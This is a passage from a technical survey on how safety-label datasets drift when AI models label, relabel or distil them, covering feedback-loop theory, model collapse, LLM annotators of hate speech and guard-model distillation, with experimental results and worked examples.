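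For a minority category, the bound can be too loose to help. The first labeller in the 1,000-prompt example reduced the self-harm share from 10% to 7.9%. If δ equals that shift of 2.1 percentage points and 80% of new labels come from the model, the bound allows a shift of 10.5 points, more than the category's entire 10% share. With 50% model labels, the limit is 4.2 points, so the share could still fall to 5.8%. A 4.2-point shift would hardly matter in a category with half of the data.

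### Why dogs stayed stable and cooks did not

Taori and Hashimoto tested the theory on photographs and generated text, so its relevance to harm labels is an inference.

The most stable case used CIFAR-5m, a set of artificial images in CIFAR-10's ten classes. Half of the images were dogs, nine times as many as in any other class. The first model trained on 50,000 correctly labelled images, and each round added 5,000 more. When the model labelled 80% of these, the share of images it called dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds. When it labelled 50%, the share rose by 0.3 points. Accuracy improved by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, because the dataset had grown tenfold.

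This is good evidence that retraining on mostly model-made labels doesn't necessarily cause runaway drift, even with an imbalanced dataset. But the experiment tracked the dog class and not the nine smaller classes, each of which made up about 5.6% of the data. If the 0.8 points came evenly from all nine, each lost less than a tenth of a point, but if they came from a single class, it lost about a seventh of its images.

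Some of the stability came from the growing dataset. When each new model instead trained on a random 50,000 of the accumulated images, the bias grew more and came closer to the theoretical limit. In a version with an underfitted network and 50% model labels, the bias fell over time, possibly because later models had more data and training time. A developer who keeps relabelling a dataset of fixed size would not get the benefit of a growing dataset.

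The outcome was very different on imSitu, a dataset of photographs of activities such as cooking, with labels for the people and objects in them. Taori and Hashimoto looked at activities in which 60% to 80% of the people were labeled "female", about 70% on average. The first model, trained only on human labels, already predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% with 80% model labels and 95% with 50% model labels.

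Initial calibration error explains most of the contrast. The first imSitu model was off by 20 points, so with a multiplier of 5 the theoretical limit soon exceeded 100% and no longer constrained the result. The first dog classifier matched its training data much more closely. Taori and Hashimoto link this to a conjecture about networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. When such a network can't reliably predict the right label, its top choices across a group of similar inputs tend to match the proportions in the training data, much as random draws would. The match should be closest when the network can easily recognise the group, as it can with dogs.

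In imSitu, the less common label's share fell from 30% in the data to 10% with the first model and 3% after the repeated rounds. The first model caused most of the loss in percentage points, but the later rounds still removed about 70% of what was left. Where men were the majority, the drift went the other way, and in activities with 20% to 40% "female" labels, the model's figure fell below 10%. This experiment comes closest of these to majority-category drift because the rarer label shrank within each kind of activity, even though the direction differed between activities.

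A developer could get an early warning by training one new model and comparing its label shares with those in its training data. This comparison gives only a lower bound on δ, because the theory requires the error to stay small for every possible labelling. It would still have distinguished imSitu from the dog data before any further rounds of retraining.

The text experiment used toxic language, which is closer to safety data, but its models wrote text rather than labeling it. Taori and Hashimoto trained GPT-2, a small language model, to complete sentences from the web. An automatic classifier rated about 23% of the human completions as toxic, compared with 14.5% of the first model's. After 13 rounds of retraining with 80% model-written completions, toxicity was still 14.5% when the model sampled its words, but it fell to 11.5% with beam search, which looks for the most likely completion.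 Repetition changed much more than toxicity did. The average completion went from 2.5 quotation marks to 5.7 with beam search, beyond the theoretical limit, and from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling. The limit doesn't strictly apply to beam search, because beam search isn't guaranteed to be calibrated.

### Chains without human labels

When *m* is zero, the theory does not guarantee protection against drift. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained long chains of image classifiers under that condition. In their label-only chains, a generator trained once on real images supplied all the pictures. A fixed classifier labelled the pictures for the first model, and each later model trained on labels from the previous one. The pictures were artificial, but only the labels could drift.

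Researchers ran 40 rounds of retraining on two digit datasets, MNIST (handwriting) and SVHN (house numbers). The models classified each digit as below five or not, and the researchers coloured the digits red or green to represent two social groups. Accuracy on real test images fell by 10% to 15%. On SVHN, the gaps between the two groups in how often they received the favourable label and in their error rates also widened by roughly 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

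The results on faces are harder to interpret. On FairFace, where the task was to predict gender, accuracy fell from 57% to chance within ten rounds. But 57% is only slightly better than guessing, and the fixed classifier had reached 88% on real faces, so the generated faces had probably lost most of the useful information before the chain began. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the models were close to chance from the first round for a similar reason. The digits are better evidence that labels degrade over a chain. They can't show that rare categories are lost first, because neither class was rare, and on MNIST the two were the same size.

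Wyllie and colleagues also found that this kind of decline is easy to miss. When they tested each classifier against its predecessor's labels, accuracy was nearly 100% and the gaps between groups almost vanished. Similarly, in the 1,000-prompt example, once the count has settled at 32, each model agrees with its training labels on about 98% of the prompts. But its accuracy against the true categories is about 87%, worse than the 90% it would get by labeling every prompt as fraud.

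The classifiers performed much better when half of their training images were real and kept their original labels than when all of the images were generated.

#### When the inputs are generated too

In another set of chains, each new generator also trained on the previous generator's pictures, and these chains failed much faster. The pictures became useless for training a classifier after about 15 rounds on MNIST, 5 on SVHN, and between 1 and 5 on the two face datasets. Men made up about 42% of the original CelebA photographs but eventually disappeared from the generated ones.

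The items that remained after retraining weren't always the most common ones. The CelebA faces drifted towards the label "unattractive", which had been slightly less common than "attractive", and the MNIST digits came to look like an 8, or like all the digits superimposed. Wyllie and colleagues conclude that the direction of this drift is hard to predict.

On the deteriorating digits, classifiers trained on their predecessors' labels ended up 10 to 20 points more accurate than classifiers trained on labels from the original fixed model, though they treated the groups less equally. The fixed model labelled poorly because the pictures had become so unlike its training data, while the chain of retrained classifiers had adapted to them. Freezing a labeller stops it from drifting, but it may label badly once the inputs change, as harmful prompts do when people invent new slang and new frauds.

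#### The STAR remedy

Wyllie and colleagues tested STAR, a sampling method that tries to balance every training batch across classes and groups. For a batch of 100 images, STAR typically draws 125 candidates. The previous classifier assigns each candidate a class, and a separate fixed model assigns it a group. With two classes and two groups, STAR aims for 25 images of each combination and fills any gaps with random candidates.

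In the label-only chains, STAR reduced the differences between groups on both digit datasets and on CelebA, but not on FairFace, where the generator produced too few faces of some races to fill the quotas. On MNIST, it also kept accuracy higher, but the difference in error rates began to rise again after about 15 rounds, partly because equal quotas moved the labels away from those in the original data. When the generators also retrained on their own pictures, balancing the generators' batches usually worked better than balancing the classifiers'.

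STAR's main weakness for safety labels is that it relies on the previous classifier's labels to determine each item's class. In the 1,000-prompt example, it would train the next model more often on the 79 prompts labelled as self-harm, but 9 of those are about fraud. The 30 self-harm prompts mislabelled as fraud would still count as fraud.

### Removing noise and forgetting signal

Repeated self-labelling improves some models and damages others. In *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) explain how it can do both, using linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. The first model learns from noisy labels. Each later model learns from fresh inputs labelled by the previous model, with no new noise added.

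The analysis covers models with more features than training examples. Such a model can't learn its predecessor's weights completely, because the examples don't cover some combinations of features. Each round therefore loses some of what the previous model had learned, both real signal and noise from the original labels. Losing the noise is a benefit. If there are at least as many examples as features, the new model copies the old one exactly.

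How fast a piece of signal fades depends on how much the inputs vary along the pattern of features that carries it. Let *s* be that variance, on a scale where an ordinary direction has a variance of 1, and let τ (tau) be the number of features divided by the number of examples, minus one. After *t* rounds of retraining, the share of the signal that survives is:

(*s* / (*s* + τ))^(*t* + 1)

With twice as many features as examples, τ is 1. A strong pattern with *s* = 25 keeps 65% of its signal after ten rounds, while a weaker one with *s* = 2 keeps about 1%. The error caused by noise in the original labels halves each round, falling to about a thousandth of its starting value after ten.

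When the signal is strong, total error falls at first as the noise disappears, then rises as the signal fades. If the rounds continue forever, the model predicts zero for every input. The researchers found a similar U-shaped curve when they retrained a neural network on CIFAR-10 with a moderate amount of label noise. With more noise, the improvement lasted longer. The classifiers for monitoring AI systems improved over five rounds of self-labelling, which could fit the early part of this curve. However, they reasoned about each item before labelling it, and the theory doesn't include that step.

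The theory doesn't include categories, but it suggests why a minority category might suffer first. A phrase that appears in half of all prompts has a variance of 0.25, while one that appears in 1% has a variance of about 0.01. Even if the rare phrase is an excellent sign of self-harm, it may be the kind of weak pattern that repeated training erases. Wu, Yang and Sun also derive a way to estimate the best stopping point from the original labelled data. Their estimate minimises average error, so a rare category could get worse for several rounds before average error starts to rise.

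### Model collapse and real inputs

Model collapse is the progressive failure of generative models that train on the output of earlier models. Rare kinds of output usually disappear first, and later models produce an increasingly narrow range. Researchers define it in several ways. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) say that a model collapses if its error grows without limit relative to that of a model trained on the same amount of real data.

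In one analysis of models that learn from one another, a source is stable if it never changes, like a supply of human data or a model that has stopped training. A model is unanchored if it learns from other models, or from itself, and no stable source reaches it even indirectly. Under the analysis's assumptions, every unanchored model collapses, and so does any model that learns from one. A model that trains on both real data and its own output in every round doesn't collapse. But a model that takes most of its data from people can still collapse if the rest comes from a group of models that train only on each other. A developer who buys labels from an outside model would therefore need to know how that model gets its own labels.

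Avoiding collapse in this sense doesn't guarantee good labels. A frozen labeller counts as a stable source even if it keeps missing 30% of self-harm prompts.

One recent experiment suggests that bias between groups can grow while a language model still seems to work well. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 27,752 human-written biographies, divided equally among 28 professions. In each of five rounds, the model wrote new biographies and was then trained on them. After each round, they gave it real biographies, asked it to choose between two professions for each, and measured how much recall differed between men and women in the same profession.

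In one version, each new biography began with about 30 tokens of human text and the same model kept training throughout. The gap score rose from 13.2 to 19.4, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 42% to 32%. After the first round, the gap had risen to 15.8 but MMLU had barely moved, which supports the idea that the gap gives an early warning. The later rounds support it less clearly, since by the third MMLU had fallen to 35.5% while the gap was still 15.9.

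The results also depended on how the model wrote the biographies. When it worked from three human examples instead of an opening passage, the gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round and fell to 13.5 by the fifth. By then MMLU accuracy was 25%, the level of random guessing, so the smaller gap may only mean that the model was doing badly for everyone. In two other versions, training restarted from the original model each round, and the gap ended at about 18 and 19. The gap widened in all four versions after one round of synthetic text, but it kept widening in only some of them. Training on the human biographies had already widened the gap from 10.3 to 13.2.

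Proskurina and colleagues also report that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, improved during the rounds. They measured it on each round's training data, so the improvement may mean only that the model's writing had become easier to predict.

These results apply only partly to AI labelling of real prompts, because wrong labels don't narrow the range of inputs. If a labeller marks a real self-harm prompt as fraud, the prompt stays in the dataset and users keep sending new ones, whereas a generator that stops producing text about self-harm leaves the next model with none to learn from.

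The labels can still degrade in a similar way. The regression version of the theory by Wu, Zhou and Su covers this case, because the inputs can be real while models supply only the answers. Collapse still occurs without a stable source, because each round's answers contain fresh random noise that the next model partly learns as if it were signal. Labels drawn at random from a model's probabilities contain this kind of noise. If a draw that should give about 10 self-harm labels among 1,000 prompts gives only 7, a model trained on it will learn a rate of about 0.7% and draw its own labels at that rate. Over many rounds the count drifts randomly, and if it reaches zero, the next model has no examples of the category. Taori and Hashimoto's bound doesn't rule this out, because it applies to the average over many possible runs, not to the single run a developer carries out.

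Full model collapse becomes a more direct concern when a developer generates the prompts as well as the labels, as the Sangfor team did for its guard model. If the generator is trained on its own earlier prompts, unusual ways of talking about self-harm could disappear from the data. With real prompts, a developer who has kept the original text can relabel it with a better labeller and recover the category.

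## Language models as annotators of harmful text

When a language model replaces human annotators, its error rates depend on the model, the instructions and the dataset, so a minority category may shrink or grow as early as the first round of labeling. Most published tests use hate speech or a two-way split between safe and harmful text, so they provide better evidence about harmful text that models miss than about harmful text that models put in the wrong category.

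### Where category errors come from

A model may define a common category more broadly than the developer does. If it counts any deception about money as fraud, it will label a message from someone who wants to disguise a suicide so that an insurer pays out as fraud. Something similar happens in a well-known set of 24,802 tweets that crowdworkers sorted into hate speech, offensive language and neither. They labeled most of the tweets offensive, and Lu and Smith (2025) note in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* that sexist remarks often end up in that category, while racist and homophobic remarks more reliably count as hate speech.

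A model that interprets a rare category too broadly overuses it instead of drifting toward the majority category. In Hakimi and colleagues' study of German TikTok comments, every combination of model and instructions labeled comments about border control as hostile to immigrants 45 to 63 percentage points more often than crowdworkers did. Words about borders combined with a negative tone seem to have been enough for the models to apply this label. Few comments were about border control, so this hardly affected the overall results.

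Ambiguous items cause errors even when the categories are clear. An expert who relabelled 120 of the TikTok comments agreed with the crowd's majority on 96% of the comments that the crowd had labelled unanimously, but on only 72% of those that had split it. People resolve such cases differently. In the main round of labelling, one crowdworker marked 37% of comments as hostile and another marked 16%. Some of these differences cancel out when there are several annotators, but a single model that always resolves doubt the same way skews the labels of all ambiguous items in the same direction.

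Requiring exactly one label per prompt also loses information. A prompt about coercing someone into self-harm involves both violence and self-harm, but the annotator can record only one of them. Developers sometimes add a default label for unclear cases, such as "other" or "no", and examples from rare categories can end up there.

*MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok favored default labels, such as "no" for hate, when labeling Bengali social media comments. In a sample of 500, human annotators found 46 hateful comments, while the models marked between 9 and 26. On average, the models missed 80% of the 46. Three of the four also overused "other" as a topic, applying it 390 to 441 times, compared with 291 for human annotators, and found only 2 to 4 of the 20 comments that people had labeled as being about technology. All four models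 agreed on about 95% of the "no" labels for hate but only about 1% of the "yes" labels, so keeping only unanimous labels would have removed nearly all of the hate the models found.

Pramanik and colleagues blame the instructions, but they didn't test a version without the defaults, and the human annotators followed the same instructions. Claude also behaved differently from the other three, using "other" only 169 times and marking 25 comments as being about technology. The defaults probably contributed, but they can't be the whole explanation.

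The examples in the prompt also affect the labels. Developers often show the model a few labelled items before the one it has to label. If they draw three at random from data in which 10% of items concern self-harm, the chance that none of the three concerns self-harm is 0.9³, or 73%. For a category that makes up 2% of the data, the chance is 94%. When a category has no example, the model has only its name and written definition to rely on, and models don't always follow definitions. Choosing examples by category instead of at random avoids this problem and takes little extra work.

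### Small annotators on imbalanced tweets

Lu and Smith combined several of these conditions in one experiment. They used two small language models, the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, to label up to 5,000 training texts from each of four datasets. Each prompt contained three randomly drawn examples, and the software restricted the model's output to a single category. They then trained RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model that developers often adapt for classification, on either the model's labels or the original human labels. They repeated each training run five times.

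The table shows the results on the tweets, including two attempted repairs. The last column is the standard deviation of macro-F1 across the five runs.

| Source of training labels | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 91.1% | 75.2% | 1.0 |
| 3B model | 86.9% | 65.2% | 1.9 |
| 7B model | 83.9% | 56.5% | 5.0 |
| 7B model, human labels for its least certain items | 81.6% | 61.4% | 3.7 |
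| 7B model, human labels where its answers changed | 89.2% | 74.1% | 0.9 |

With the 7B model's labels, accuracy fell by 7 points and macro-F1 by 19, which suggests that performance fell most on the smaller categories. With three categories, F1 scores of 90%, 80% and zero would give a macro-F1 of 56.7%, so a classifier could reach a figure like this while almost never identifying hate speech correctly. Lu and Smith also examined the errors by hand and found that both the annotating models and the classifiers trained on their labels did consistently worse on minority classes. They don't report recall for each class, so it isn't clear how much hate speech was mislabelled as "offensive" and how much as "neither".

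They describe the result as a mild form of model collapse. A simpler explanation is enough, because there was only one round of labelling and the tweets were real. The annotators were biased against the smaller classes, and the classifiers learned that bias.

Imbalance wasn't the only cause of poor results. On film reviews, which are evenly split between positive and negative, macro-F1 stayed within a point of the score with human labels. But on product listings in four slightly uneven categories, the 3B model's labels reduced macro-F1 from 96.2% to 66.6%. With the 7B model's labels it was 92.9%, and the 7B model also did better than the 3B model on sentences from party manifestos. Its worse result on the tweets is an exception in this study and doesn't show that larger annotators generally do more damage.

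Adding more machine-labelled texts soon stopped helping. Lu and Smith explain this by splitting the classifier's expected error into two parts:

total error ≈ KL(*P* ‖ *P*ₛ) + E[KL(*P*ₛ ‖ *P̂*)]

*P* stands for the true probabilities of each label given the text, *P*ₛ for those of the language model's labels, and *P̂* for the trained classifier's. KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and E is an average over possible training sets. More training data reduces the second term by bringing the classifier closer to the language model's labels, but it does not change the gap between those labels and the truth.

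#### Two repairs that used human labels

In one repair, Lu and Smith ranked the 7B model's labels by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over several categories, and replaced the most uncertain 5% or 25% with human labels. In the result reported for the tweets, this recovered only about a quarter of the lost macro-F1, and accuracy fell further. The model was probably confident about many of its mistakes, which a filter based on uncertainty can't find.

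The other repair was to label each text several times with different examples in the prompt and use a human label wherever the model's answer changed. This recovered about 94% of the lost macro-F1, which suggests that many of the damaging labels depended on which examples were in the prompt. That would be expected if random draws often left out the rare category.

Both repairs used correct human labels, so neither shows that a language model can fix its own annotations. Lu and Smith don't report how many answers changed. If a large share did, much of the improvement may have come from having more human labels, and a fair test would have given the same number of human labels to randomly chosen tweets.

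### Stronger annotators and more labels

Hakimi and colleagues got a much more favourable result with GPT-5.2 and the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. They trained four small classifiers on 3,800 human labels, on machine labels for the same number of comments, and on machine labels for 24,774 comments. They tested every classifier against the majority judgement of at least three crowdworkers. About 22% of the test comments were hostile to immigrants, so the minority class was not very rare.

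The table gives F1 for the hostile class, averaged over the four classifiers, with the lowest and highest scores in brackets. Each classifier's score is an average over ten runs.

| Source of training labels | 3,800 labels | 24,774 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators, two questions | 59.2% (57.3–60.3) | not tested |
| GPT-5.2, two questions | 61.3% (59.6–63.5) | 61.9% (56.0–65.6) |
| Qwen3.5, two questions | 58.5% (56.3–59.9) | 61.3% (60.0–62.9) |
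| GPT-5.2, one question | 58.6% (58.5–58.7) | 62.4% (61.6–63.2) |

With the larger set of labels and the two-question format, three of the four classifiers did better when trained on GPT-5.2's labels than on human labels, and all four did better with Qwen3.5's, though one by only 0.1 points. The exception for GPT-5.2 was german-bert, whose F1 fell from 60.9% to 56.0% when it was trained on more of GPT-5.2's labels.

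The left-hand column is the best guide to annotator quality because the number of labels is the same. GPT-5.2 did about two points better than the crowdworkers, and Qwen3.5 did slightly worse. But each human training label came from a single crowdworker, and crowdworkers often disagreed. Collecting three votes per training comment might have closed the gap but would have tripled the price. The result shows that a strong model can match one crowdworker, which is a lower standard than matching a careful panel.

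Label volume explains most of Qwen3.5's advantage at the larger size, where its average rose by 2.8 points. The one-question version of GPT-5.2 gained 3.8 points. These were the weaker labels at 3,800, so on this task quantity made up for some loss of quality. Lu and Smith, by contrast, found an early plateau with much smaller annotators. Hakimi and colleagues had no human-labelled set of the larger size, which would have cost about $2,000 at their rates. Their result therefore favours machine labels on a fixed budget, but doesn't show that they are better than the same number of human labels.

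The label definition also had its own effect. The one-question version combined the separate questions about topic and tone and also counted opposition to immigration policy as hostility, so the format and the definition changed together. Its labels agreed with the crowd's on 77% of the test comments, compared with 84% for the two-question version, and nearly all of the extra errors were harmless comments marked as hostile. The change lowered F1 by 2.7 points with 3,800 labels but did not lower it on average with 24,774.

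The classifiers trained on machine labels showed the opposite of majority-category drift. Of roughly 220 hostile comments in the test set, those trained on the larger set of Qwen3.5 labels missed 49 to 61, while those trained on human labels missed about 65 to 75. The Qwen3.5-trained classifiers also produced more false alarms for each hostile comment they missed.

The classifiers trained on machine labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Those trained on human labels made 2% to 14% of their errors with confidence above 90%. The figure was 11% to 30% with GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% with Qwen3.5's. If a developer used these classifiers to label the next round of data and kept only the confident labels, more of the errors would remain in the data.

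### Comparisons at equal size

*LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer advantage for human labels. Two experts marked whether tweets contained concrete information about a threat. The researchers kept only the tweets on which both experts agreed, which left 1,497 for training and 400 for testing. Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, labelled another 11,451. The researchers then trained four small classifiers on each kind of label.

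Classifiers trained on 1,497 human labels scored 2.9 to 3.3 F1 points higher than those trained on 1,497 machine labels. Using all 11,451 machine labels reduced the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. Training on the human labels and all the machine labels together beat training on the human labels alone for only one of the four classifiers. These human labels were much cleaner than the single crowdworker judgements in the TikTok study, which may explain why they were harder to beat. Removing the disputed tweets made the test easier than real traffic would be.

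The F1 scores are for the relevant tweets, which were the majority at about 62%, so the effect on irrelevant tweets has to be inferred from the reported accuracy and recall. If the test set had the same mix as the full set of annotated tweets, average recall with the full set of machine labels stayed at about 94% for relevant tweets but fell from about 94% to 87% for irrelevant ones. Almost all of the loss in recall was therefore in the smaller class, even though the instructions told Llama to choose "irrelevant" when uncertain. Because the irrelevant tweets were harmless, the result was more false alarms and not more missed threats.

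Earlier work with GPT-4 found a similar pattern. In *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, Pangakis and Wolken (2024) repeated 14 classification tasks from social science, most of them outside safety, and trained classifiers on 1,000 labels from either people or GPT-4. For BERT, a small model similar to RoBERTa, median recall was higher with GPT-4's labels than with human labels (74% against 54%), but median precision was lower (50% against 71%). The median F1 gap across the tasks was only about four points in favour of human labels, which hides a large change in the kind of error.

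### Recall for individual categories

More recent models also tend to overuse the harmful label when the question is broad. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku marked 22.3% of about 1.25 million online news comments as toxic. It caught 65.1% of the comments that human annotators considered toxic and wrongly flagged 18.8% of the rest. These figures imply that about 7.6% of the comments were toxic by the human standard. Haiku therefore made the minority category about three times too large, even though it missed about a third of the toxic comments, and only about one in five of its toxic labels was correct.

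In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), GPT-5 mini relabelled a set of about 7,800 texts that people had already checked for hate speech. It changed 748 labels from non-hate to hate and 270 from hate to non-hate. Recall for hate was 91.8% and precision was 81.7%.

A model can have high recall for harm in general but low recall for a particular kind. *ParsHate* (2026), a study of hate speech in Persian, compared how well two models identified the target of the hate in the same texts. LLaMA-3 did well on political hate, the dominant type, with an F1 of 0.89, but scored close to zero on rare targets such as ethnicity and occupation. GPT-5 often found more than 60% of the cases with rare targets, though with low precision.

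Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, found that recall can also depend on which aspect of harm a model judges. When they merged all kinds of harm into one "unsafe" label, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had at least 92% recall on each of four datasets.

The results varied much more when the models judged one aspect of a text at a time. On the online news comments, both models had recall above 90% for offensive wording, but recall for harmful intent was 33% for GPT-5.2 and 25% for Gemini. The answers counted as correct in this test came from another model's scores. In the one dataset where the team checked those scores against existing human labels, the two agreed on 75% of items for intent. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but the pattern is consistent with models relying on offensive words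 and missing harm expressed politely. Newer, stronger models may do better.

### Relabelling WildGuardMix

In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) checked safety labels already in use. They had six university students relabel 1,275 training prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset of about 92,000 items for training and testing guard models. The researchers chose difficult prompts, which a group of small classifiers had given a probability of harm between 35% and 65%.

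The students' labels matched the originals on 72.5% of the prompts. The students changed 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe, so the original labels missed harm slightly more often than they exaggerated it. The imbalance came from adversarial prompts, which disguise a request, for example as role-play or fiction. The students changed 18.7% of these from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of the other prompts.

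Ferrao and colleagues suggest that such disguises mislead automated labellers more than people. But the original labels came only partly from a language model reading the finished prompt. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) report that about 87% of the training items were synthetic. The team generated prompts intended to be harmful or benign, then used a program to rewrite some with two to seven jailbreak tactics. GPT-4 then checked the labels of many items, and the team recategorised those that didn't match the intention. About 11% of the items were human-written prompts from existing safety datasets, and another 2% were real user prompts with labels from OpenAI's moderation tool. Only the separate test set was labelled by a vote of three human annotators.

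Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the rewriting. Wrapping a benign request in jailbreak tactics could make it harmful, or at least make it look harmful, while its label still reflected the original intention. This would be a fault in how the team made the data, and a better annotating model would fix it only if the team let that model's labels replace the intended ones.

The 27.5% disagreement also isn't an error rate for the whole dataset. When Rao and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with human votes on 500 less selectively chosen items, the two agreed on whether the prompt was harmful in 92% of cases. The students also disagreed with one another on some of the difficult prompts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 (zero is chance agreement and one is perfect agreement).

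Ferrao and colleagues tested whether the new labels were more useful by training the same classifier in the same way on both versions. Average F1 for harmful prompts rose only from 0.800 with the original labels to 0.811 with the students' labels, even though more than a quarter of the labels had changed. It reached 0.822 when the training data also included the students' descriptions of what each user wanted. The gain can't be traced to particular kinds of harm because the classifier only separated safe prompts from harmful ones.

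## Distilling a large guard model into a small one

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Developers use it for guard models because a classifier that screens every prompt has to be fast and cheap to run. The student can copy the teacher's bias against a minority category, correct part of it, or make it worse. Researchers have studied this mainly on photographs, but da Cruz Filho and colleagues' small guard models provide a detailed example from AI safety.

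### What the student trains on

The student can train on the teacher's hard labels or on its soft ones. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher's pet*, give the standard loss, which mixes the teacher's probabilities with true labels:

loss = (1 / *N*) × Σₙ [(1 − α) × ℓ(*y*ₙ, *x*ₙ) + α × Σₖ *p*ₖ(*x*ₙ) × ℓ(*k*, *x*ₙ)]

*N* is the number of training items, *y*ₙ is the true label of item *x*ₙ, and *p*ₖ(*x*ₙ) is the teacher's probability for category *k*. ℓ(*k*, *x*) is the student's cross-entropy loss for category *k*. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the student relies on the teacher.

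Suppose a prompt is about self-harm, but the teacher assigns 80% probability to fraud and 20% to self-harm. With α = 0.5, the two terms train the student towards 60% self-harm, which still favours the correct category. A developer who distils a guard model on unlabelled prompts has no true labels, so α has to be 1. The target is then 20% self-harm with soft labels and 0% with hard labels.

Many developers also raise the temperature, *T*, which divides the teacher's raw scores before they become probabilities. A temperature of 2 turns 80% and 20% into 67% and 33%. This is the reverse of sharpening, and it gives the student more information about the teacher's second-ranked category. The ranking stays the same, so a student that matches the softened probabilities exactly still outputs fraud.

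In the 1,000-prompt example, a student that reproduces the teacher's labels perfectly has a training loss of zero and a self-harm recall of 70%. If it correctly classified any of the 30 self-harm prompts that the teacher labelled as fraud, its loss would go up.

### Random and systematic errors

As with retraining, a student can average out errors that are scattered at random among similar prompts, but only if the teacher labels most of those prompts correctly. If the teacher correctly labels a random 40% of one kind of oblique self-harm prompt and labels the rest as fraud, the student's top prediction is fraud for all of them, and recall on that group falls from 40% to zero.

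*Multistage Collaborative Knowledge Distillation from a Large Language Model* (2023) gives an example of a student model correcting its teacher's errors. The researchers trained the student on 4,000 items labelled by a language model, then divided new sentences into two halves according to how well the teacher had scored on them. The student nearly matched the teacher on the better half and beat it on the worse half. Selecting sentences on which the teacher did badly favours the student on that half, but the student also scored higher overall. The task was to generate structured text, so the result is weak evidence about how a student would assign categories.

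Systematic errors are different because the student can learn them as a rule. In *Pseudo2Real* (2025), a study of speech recognition, a teacher transcribed "said" as "side" in accented speech and sometimes added the words "full stop". Students trained on its transcripts made both mistakes on new recordings.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains the difference by what the student can fit. A student corrects its teacher when it can't reproduce the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors. Scattered misses are hard to reproduce because nearly identical prompts have different labels. But if a teacher misses self-harm whenever the user writes as a fictional character, a student can easily learn that exception. The original WildGuardMix labels may contain errors of this kind, since the students who relabelled them found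 more missed harm in disguised prompts.

The theory describes strong students with weak teachers, whereas guard distillation usually pairs a weak student with a strong teacher. A small student may lack the capacity to learn some of the teacher's subtler mistakes, but this could also keep it from learning a subtle minority category.

Systematic label errors don't always reduce overall accuracy more than random ones do. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021) compared random errors with realistic ones, which mostly confuse similar classes, at the same error rate. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, most training methods produced more accurate models with the realistic errors. On CIFAR-10, the results were mixed. A model with good overall accuracy could still mislabel most of one class as a similar class.

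### Higher averages and worse hardest classes

*Teacher's pet* first reported that distillation can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on the hardest classes. Lukasik and colleagues at Google compared students trained on true labels alone with students that also learned from a teacher. In the results below, the teacher and student had the same architecture. In the long-tailed datasets, which have a few large classes and many small ones, the largest class had 100 times as many training images as the smallest.

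| Dataset | Average accuracy, true labels only | Average accuracy, distilled | Hardest classes, true labels only | Hardest classes, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.4% | 76.4% | 23.6% | 22.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 75.2% | 52.1% | 54.7% |
| Long-tailed CIFAR-100 | 43.2% | 45.4% | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| Long-tailed CIFAR-10 | 76.0% | 77.9% | 60.3% | 64.7% |

"Hardest classes" means the ten classes with the lowest accuracy, except on long-tailed CIFAR-10, where it means the single worst class. The researchers picked the worst classes separately for each model, so the two columns may cover different classes.

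The evidence is strongest for ImageNet. In a separate set of experiments with six combinations of larger and smaller networks, accuracy on the ten hardest classes fell in all six, by 0.4 to 3.8 points. Average accuracy rose in four of the combinations and did not change by more than half a point in any of them.

The counterexample is long-tailed CIFAR-10, where distillation raised accuracy on the hardest class by 4.4 points, more than twice the average gain, despite the severe imbalance. Lukasik and colleagues suggest that a class can benefit if the model can learn it from a few examples. Ten broad classes such as ships and dogs are easier to tell apart than 100 narrower ones. Distillation might therefore preserve accuracy better on a short list of clearly different harms than on a long list of overlapping ones, though nobody tested that here.

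#### Confident mistakes

The researchers traced the losses to classes that the teacher confidently got wrong. They measured this with the margin, the teacher's probability for the true class minus its highest probability for any other class. If a teacher gives a self-harm prompt 20% for self-harm and 75% for fraud, the margin is −55 points. On long-tailed CIFAR-100, they sorted the classes into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy, and the average margin was negative in five of them. The student was generally less accurate than the teacher on those five groups, so it amplified the teacher's errors.

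The teacher's mistakes appeared on test images. It probably classified nearly all of its training images correctly, and the student trained on the same images along with their true labels. When a guard model labels new prompts, however, its mistakes go into the student's training set. Guard distillation could therefore pass on more of the teacher's bias than these experiments did.

Their remedy, AdaAlpha, relies less on the teacher for classes it handles badly. It gives each class its own α:

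α for class *y* = max(0, average of [*p*(*y*) − mean probability of the other classes])

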